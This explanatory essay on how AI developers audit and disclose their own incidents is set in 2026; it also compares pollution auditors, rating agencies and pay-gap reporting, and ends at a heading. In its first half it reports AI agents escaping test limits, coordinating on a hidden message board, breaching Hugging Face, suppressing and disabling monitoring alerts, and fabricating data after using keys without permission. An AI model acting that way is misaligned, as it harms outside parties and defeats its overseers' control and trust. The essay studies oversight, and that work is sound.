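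Publishing more information also does not guarantee that anyone will check it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is long and detailed, and includes Claude's review of the assessment of its own risks. Anthropic's trust also had the power to request an outside review but had not done so, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

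## Who noticed, disclosed and corrected the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software when the AI agents in the test, which worked through long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. Developers run such tests partly to find dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone, but this one harmed an outside company. Reports of other incidents followed, at OpenAI and elsewhere. Such incidents are a harder test of self-audit than a benchmark is, because a developer that admits to one invites lawsuits and may have to stop valuable work.

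### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August describe several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
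- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity test and noticed the message board, but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- **5 July:** The security team found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, which had crashed the day before. It took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.
- **7 July:** The tests resumed. A day later, agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.

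OpenAI detected the problem more than once. On 27 June the staff on call rated its severity too low to stop the test. The people leading the July response didn't know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. They repaired the service, but the tests then resumed with a model that had been in training while agents were using the old board. As at NASA before the loss of *Challenger*, the people who had seen the warning signs did not decide whether to continue.

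OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in the two documents. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the blog post that they "should have".

OpenAI also had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate how well the monitoring it had in July would have worked, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. An alert also does little good if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did on 27 June.

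### Who discovered the attack

Hugging Face itself discovered the attack. It contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

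The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to the tests.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. It was triggered by agents breaking into OpenAI's systems, an incident that OpenAI treats as separate from the events that led to the attack. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21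 July.

Hugging Face found the attack, and the two companies worked out together who had carried it out. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, OpenAI might not have started investigating when it did. Hugging Face would probably have identified the source eventually, since it had the name of the server. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day.

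### Finding an incident and disclosing it

The attack on Hugging Face was unusual in how quickly the public heard about it.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned | What the developer then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to the internet without permission | October 2025 and April 2026 | OpenAI | 16 September 2026, from OpenAI | Published both cases with its new disclosure policy |
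| OpenAI agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring 2026 | OpenAI, and later outside researchers | 4 September, from the researchers | Promised rules on disclosure |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, looking back at old tests | 30 July, from Anthropic | Paused some tests and training |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Shut down the main model and paused some training |
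| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | OpenAI | By 25 September, from OpenAI | Stopped the run and paused more training |

OpenAI noticed the wiki incident, but outside researchers disclosed it to the public. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident.

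NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Hospital staff made a similar judgement when they left known side effects out of their incident reports.

NDTV also reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it. OpenAI may already have known about the intrusion, as it had about the wiki.

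Public cases are therefore a poor guide to how good developers are at finding their own incidents. Suppose a developer finds 50 incidents and publishes none, and outsiders come across five of them. The public concludes that outsiders found every incident, although the developer had found all five and 45 more. If outsiders never look, every known incident comes from the developer, and nobody hears about the ones it missed.

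Staying silent about an incident is riskier for a developer when its agent wrote to public websites, where anyone can find the traces, than when the agent misbehaved inside the developer's own network, where outsiders can't find any.

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces them to misconfigured tests dating back to April. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported incidents months late.

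OpenAI's announcement probably gave other developers a reason to look through their old tests. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and publishing what it found. But the organisations it had breached would have been better off if a check had caught the agents in April.

### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes the case as the first that a state has brought over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on his allegations. Four of those in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concern how OpenAI checked itself:

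- OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but it did not comply with its own internal policies.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment.
- By its own account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later.
- It admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

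OpenAI's own reports support much of the second allegation. They support "missed" better than "ignored", although the staff on call on 27 June saw the activity and let the test run. The third allegation fits those reports less well, because they describe OpenAI's own alarm starting the investigation and Hugging Face helping to confirm the link. If Bonta proved the first allegation, it would do the most damage to the case for self-audit, because OpenAI would have broken its own rules.

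By the time of the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, according to the complaint as described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If OpenAI and Bonta's office counted the same kind of event, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks, and some may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge how serious the unpublished ones were.

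The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI rejects the suit's picture of the company. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and its new disclosure policy, and says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. This partly answers the charge of secrecy, but he says less about the weeks before the attack, which are the focus of most of the complaint's criticism of OpenAI's testing.

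Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be only $400,000. A court might count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements. His other requests are probably a greater risk to OpenAI. He wants the court to order it to change how it develops and tests models, and to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

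### What the developers corrected

OpenAI made its first repair on 5 July, before any outsider had exposed the problem. The repair blocked known routes to the internet but did not stop the agents from looking for others, and it failed within days.

OpenAI made its larger corrections after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. OpenAI stopped the test, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. In August it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. At the end of the month its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI said the work had caused "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

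Anthropic said in its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

A pause gives a developer time to correct the cause, and OpenAI found part of the cause in its own training, where models had sometimes received rewards after using methods it had not intended. The test also contained tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI now says it is training models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

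In August, OpenAI announced that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On 20 September, in another incident, an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. Bonta alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK.

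If the allegation is right, it has at least three possible explanations, each of which would need a different fix: the alert may not have reached the responders, they may have received it and broken the rule, or OpenAI may not have classed this kind of escape as severe.

By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to the incident of 20 September, which OpenAI itself had discovered. An Associated Press report links it to summer incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

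Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best example of self-correction among the year's incidents, because OpenAI found the fault itself and gave up a planned release in response.

But OpenAI made that decision two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when several attorneys general were already asking about its agents. A company may correct a fault before anyone exposes it because it expects to be exposed. A correction made after exposure might also have happened without it. For example, OpenAI gave the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason for the safeguards it announced in August.

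In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet and exchange messages, but the tests continued. After July, similar behaviour led to pauses that delayed the company's most important work. This comparison is more informative than the order of any two events. It suggests that increased outside scrutiny helped, but OpenAI had also learned from the attack how much damage its agents could do, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

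Most of these corrections also rely on monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of Bonta's complaint. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting this, but the finding makes a lack of alerts weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

### OpenAI's disclosure policy

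OpenAI promised a disclosure policy the day after the researchers published their findings about the wiki, and released it on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it had often waited to combine several cases in one report.

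Under the policy, any employee can flag an incident. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams then investigate and decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
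| Complex, for example because it affects another company | No fixed timetable |

The attack on Hugging Face would have fallen under the reporting track that has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Some delay can be justified in such cases, since a victim may need time to close a security hole before others learn about it. But companies also have the most reason to keep their most serious incidents quiet. A final deadline with room for a justified extension would address both concerns. When OpenAI came forward in July, Hugging Face had already published about the attack. OpenAI's policy will face a harder test when the company finds a serious incident that no outsider knows about.

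Reuters reports that OpenAI has promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". Under that rule, it should have disclosed the wiki episode. But its staff still decide what to publish, and no outsider can appeal against a decision to keep an incident private.

OpenAI published six reports with the policy. In one case, a model that could not find some earnings figures used access keys without permission, then made the figures up. According to NDTV, OpenAI warned that the six reports did not cover all known cases or represent their range or severity. OpenAI also said the reports did not show how often its models misbehave.

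A count of published reports can't show that frequency, which is what a regulator or customer would most like to know. After the July attack, OpenAI used its monitors to search the records of millions of model runs. It could do the same with a random sample every month, have people check the runs the monitors flag and some they don't, and publish the rate.

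## Outside auditors and what makes them reliable

Even if OpenAI published such a rate, readers would have to trust the company to draw the sample fairly and judge the runs honestly. An outside auditor could do both. But an auditor who wants more work from a client has a reason to please it, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India measured the effect of this incentive.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

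In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an independent environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

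The system had safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors, recertified them every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. Each team had to include people with degrees in engineering, chemistry and biology, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. An honest auditor would have lost money at the average price, so some auditors presumably never took the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

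The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- **Selection:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
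- **Re-checks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they had no clients among them to please.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

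Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors didn't expect these checks, so the results show how they had been reporting under the old system. For particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

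The auditors appear to have invented figures that would pass without attracting attention. They put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the particulate limit and the limit itself, a range in which the colleges found only 19%. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters properly that day, much as hospital staff wash their hands when they spot an observer. This could explain some of the gap, but not the pattern.

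Under the new rules, the share of false "compliant" readings fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues also describe the reported pollution as 50% to 70% higher, relative to the re-checks. These percentages are the share of the auditors' underreporting that the new rules removed. Their tables show that auditors under the old rules had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges did. Chance could explain the lower estimate of the reduction.

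The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had imposed such penalties on about 10% of the plants by cutting off their water or electricity.

The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen that bacteria use up as they break down waste in water, shows why the cuts made so little difference to compliance. Among plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.21 standard deviations would lower it by about 43 milligrams per litre, which would still leave the average plant at about five times the limit.

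The size of the cut is also uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were real, since the same plants had polluted heavily before.

### Which of the changes mattered

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring an auditor business despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was given. An auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory tests would have good reason to skip them.

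Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the first year of the experiment, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. Extra income alone doesn't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the money on better measurements at all the plants it audited.

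There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect of its own. The pollution auditors reported under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers also reassigned auditors at that point, and auditors could now see how the bonus formula scored their first-year readings. Either change could explain part of the jump. The evidence on re-checks is more tentative. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at plants under those rules.

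The re-checks covered enough visits that auditors had reason to take them seriously. If an auditor made up the results of ten visits, there was an 89% chance that the colleges would re-check at least one of them, assuming they chose visits independently.

These results limit how far unconscious bias can explain bad audits. Moore and colleagues argued that auditors sincerely come to believe what suits their clients, but auditors who report measurements they never took know that they made them up.

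### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and regulators in many countries use the grades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans into securities called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and paid the agencies to rate them. Many CDOs with the highest ratings later lost much of their value.

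Griffin and Tang (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared a single agency's ratings team, which was closer to the agency's business interests, with its internal surveillance team. The surveillance team judged CDOs more accurately, and the difference in accuracy between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Some of the agency's own staff could therefore judge the risk better than its published ratings reflected, which makes it less likely that the ratings were just honest mistakes about new products.

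Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Different rating methods alone wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the business at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for issuers to pay only for favourable ratings, but they could still choose the agency they expected to be most lenient.

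Companies also choose and pay the auditors who attest to their financial controls, yet those auditors rated faults as more serious than managers did. One likely reason is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but it had no routine re-checks to identify them.

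### What an outside auditor needs

An auditor's reliability therefore depends on who chooses it, who pays it and whether anyone re-checks its work. For audits of AI developers, it also depends on what the auditor can see and who controls what it publishes. Access and publication caused little trouble in Gujarat, where anyone with the right equipment could sample a chimney and the report went to the regulator in a fixed format.

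Access matters because a company can mislead an auditor without showing it anything false. Suppose a developer has records of 100 training runs, and its model misbehaved in ten. If an auditor picks 20 runs at random, the chance of missing all ten bad ones is a little under 10%. If the developer picks the 20, the auditor may see no misbehaviour, even if every record is genuine.

A favourable report can be less informative when the audited organisation controls publication. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at that level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If its published review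 is favourable, readers won't know whether they would have seen an unfavourable one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit can establish. The auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level. The first level covers audits of particular systems within a limited time, and the fourth requires continuous checking that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

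Developers have usually asked outsiders only to add to their internal assessments. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it carries out under its own safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, likewise thinks outside assessment should complement internal work. This division of labour makes sense because insiders know more about their models. But outsiders may do little to correct a company's assessment if they see only the evidence the company used.

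Outsiders have also usually arrived late. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies used to bring them in close to a model's release, too late to see misbehaviour during training or during the company's own use of the model. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, says training records matter because, for example, a developer may have trained a model to pass tests of whether it resists being shut down. An outsider who sees only the final model can't tell whether a good result came from that training.

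### The price of access

Many AI evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, is not accepting money from OpenAI either.

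But a company can still withdraw access. METR was able to assess models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement because anyone can download those models. It can't assess an unreleased OpenAI model unless OpenAI agrees. The need for access can therefore influence an unpaid evaluator much as a fee would.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise. For instance, METR gave companies a "silent exit option" and set a relatively high bar for challenging the redactions they asked for. The companies also had some colourful supporting details removed, and the report does not always note these removals.

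Some evidence points the other way. Five months after METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report on automated research, Anthropic gave METR far more access than it had before. So one critical review didn't end the relationship, though by then Anthropic had publicly promised to give evaluators access and would have found it awkward to exclude its best-known evaluator.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

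An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to do the same and to give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models deceive people) and Goodfire (which analyses what happens inside models). The terms vary a good deal.

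| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Code, data and training records relevant to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier training and test runs |
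| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI approves |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

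The evaluators do not claim that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo called its own pilot a first step towards broader access, and thinks a truly independent assessment needs everything an employee could see, including records a developer might prefer to hide.

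METR has more freedom at OpenAI in one respect, because it can set its own priorities within the run it will study for misbehaviour, OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

Of the four, Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says their main audience is OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend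 on it financially or operationally. A possible takeover target could meet that rule and still have a reason to stay on good terms with its potential buyer.

The limits on talking to staff may matter most, because an employee can tell an auditor where to look. Sydney Von Arx founded Nightingale, the group that discovered the posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. She told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

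If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could deter the people an auditor most needs to hear from from coming forward. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It also pointed out that embedded evaluations have no standards yet.

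Apollo also can't publish employees' claims unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is partly sensible, since one employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. But an auditor with narrow access to records may have to drop a claim that one with wide access could usually check.

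OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, since its training methods are valuable and evaluators may later work for a rival. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that assessors will see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, which is more than outsiders usually get. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may still withhold data for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Apollo often won't be able to tell whether the reason is genuine.

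Under its agreement, Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This avoids part of the secrecy problem, because the committee will see results about internal-only models that the public won't.

These pilots belong near the bottom of the levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, because they are short and OpenAI controls much of the evidence. METR's position at Anthropic is stronger, because it can publicly dispute redactions and Anthropic's staff can talk to it as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR and could stop inviting it, whereas bank inspectors work for the government and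 a bank can't choose or remove them.

Auditors also need enough time and people. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on OpenAI's premises. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. A larger team with the same access could have read more of the records itself.

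Even limited access can reveal faults that a company has missed. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

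### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of the non-profit Fathom, want governments to license private organisations that would check AI developers. Governments would set safety goals and supervise these organisations, which would compete for developers' business. Supporters argue that governments can't hire enough specialists to examine every model themselves, and that competition would encourage better and cheaper tests.

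Opponents worry that verifiers would compete by being lenient. The old Gujarat system is close to a test of this, because the regulator licensed the auditors and the plants chose among them. Competition pushed the price of an audit so low that a proper one would have lost money. A government could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it could find out independently that the verifier had been lenient.

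The Gujarat reforms suggest a better design. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would assign each developer a qualified evaluator by lottery and pay the evaluator a flat fee. The lottery would have to account for expertise, since a group that specialises in biological weapons can't replace one that studies deception. With only a few capable evaluators, a developer would often get the one it would have chosen anyway, but that evaluator would no longer depend on the developer for its next assignment.

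Re-checks would be harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods, so a large difference between them usually meant that the auditor was wrong. But two careful teams can examine the same AI model and honestly disagree about how dangerous it is. If a government paid verifiers to agree with each other, they might converge on the answer that was safest for their careers. The government could instead re-check the parts that have a definite answer, such as how many runs in a random sample broke a stated rule. A second team would count those runs from the original records without seeing the first team's figures.

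## What changed when voluntary equality reporting became compulsory

A gender pay gap is also a definite figure, because a second team could recalculate it from the same payroll. Governments have tried several ways of getting employers to calculate and disclose figures like this. Britain asked employers to do so voluntarily for years before passing a law that required it. Switzerland passed a law without penalties, and New York City passed one that largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

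### From four companies to ten thousand

In September 2011 the British government launched Think, Act, Report, a voluntary scheme for employers with at least 150 staff. They were supposed to look for problems with equal pay, deal with them and publish their progress. The Equality Act 2010 already gave ministers the power to make private employers publish their pay gaps, but they kept it in reserve. Theresa May, the minister defending the scheme, said that employers who are forced to act do so "only to the point at which they have to do it", according to HRZone.

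By August 2014 more than 200 companies had signed up to the voluntary scheme, but only four had published details of their pay gap, according to Doyle Clayton's *Voluntary Gender Pay Gap Reporting Not Working* (2014). Friends Life and Genesis Housing gave figures for each grade of staff, while Tesco and AstraZeneca gave general figures. The scheme eventually had almost 300 signatories, and about 3% of them are known to have published their pay gap.

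*Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 855 private and non-profit employers from just before the law changed. Two-thirds had never calculated their pay gap. A third had, but only 3% of all the employers had published it, or about one in eleven of those that knew their gap.

May later became prime minister, and in 2017 her government made reporting compulsory for employers with at least 250 staff. Every year, they must publish their average pay gaps and the share of women in each quarter of their pay scale, on their own website and a government one. According to the UK Government's *100% of UK employers publish gender pay gap data*, all of the roughly 10,000 employers it had identified as covered by the rule published their figures.

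The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the rule and can seek court orders and unlimited fines against employers that don't publish. Employers face no penalty for having a large gap. The government also has a list of who should report, so it can see who is missing. Reporting is still voluntary for employers below the threshold, and fewer than 600 of them publish each year.

Full compliance means only that employers published a figure, which could still be wrong. Employers count their own staff and calculate the figures themselves. In the first two years, some gave their bonus gap in pounds when the form asked for a percentage.

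### What a pay gap can hide

The published gap is the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay, as a percentage of men's pay. It doesn't compare people doing the same job. In an invented example, a company pays every senior employee £30 an hour and every junior employee £15. If 40 of its 100 men and 20 of its 100 women are senior, men average £21 and women £18. The gap is about 14%, although the company pays men and women equally in each job.

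The company could shrink this gap without raising anyone's pay. If it contracted out the jobs of 40 junior women, the average for the remaining 60 women would rise to £20, and the gap would fall below 5%. A falling gap is therefore weak evidence that an employer has improved, unless someone also tracks individual employees' pay.

### Slower pay growth for men

Blundell and colleagues followed individuals, using official pay records for 1% of the workforce from 2013 to 2021. They compared employees of companies just above and just below the 250-person threshold. They classified each company by its size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the policy, so that companies shrinking to avoid the duty would not distort the comparison.

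The law narrowed the gap in hourly pay by about 3 percentage points from a starting point of 16%, a reduction of 19%. Men's pay ended up 2.9% lower than it would otherwise have been, or roughly 47p an hour for a man on about £16. Women's pay did not clearly change. Employers gave men smaller rises and don't seem to have cut anyone's pay. Blundell and colleagues attribute the smaller rises to lower growth in bonuses and fewer promotions.

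Whether this counts as success depends on the goal. The law brought men's and women's pay closer together, but the average woman at these companies was no better off. Companies on both sides of the threshold may have raised women's pay because they compete for the same staff, which would hide a benefit. Blundell and colleagues found no sign of this, though they don't regard their check as conclusive.

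The 19% applies to people who stayed with the same employer. When the analysis also included people who joined or left, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance. The study covers only companies with 200 to 300 employees. *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a separate study, in which the gap narrowed between the first and second years of reporting only at companies with 250 to 499 employees. This may be why the average published gap in mean pay has hardly moved, from around 14% in the first year to 13% five years later.

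Publicity probably explains some of the effect. Companies with larger pay gaps ranked lower in surveys of their reputation among women, and companies that had spent more on advertising before the law, and so had more reputation to protect, seem to have narrowed their gaps more. Evidence from other countries is mixed. In Austria, where employers give pay figures only to their staff, a similar study found no effect on the gap. In Denmark, the figures also stayed inside companies, but men's pay growth slowed much as it did in Britain.

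### The Swiss law without penalties

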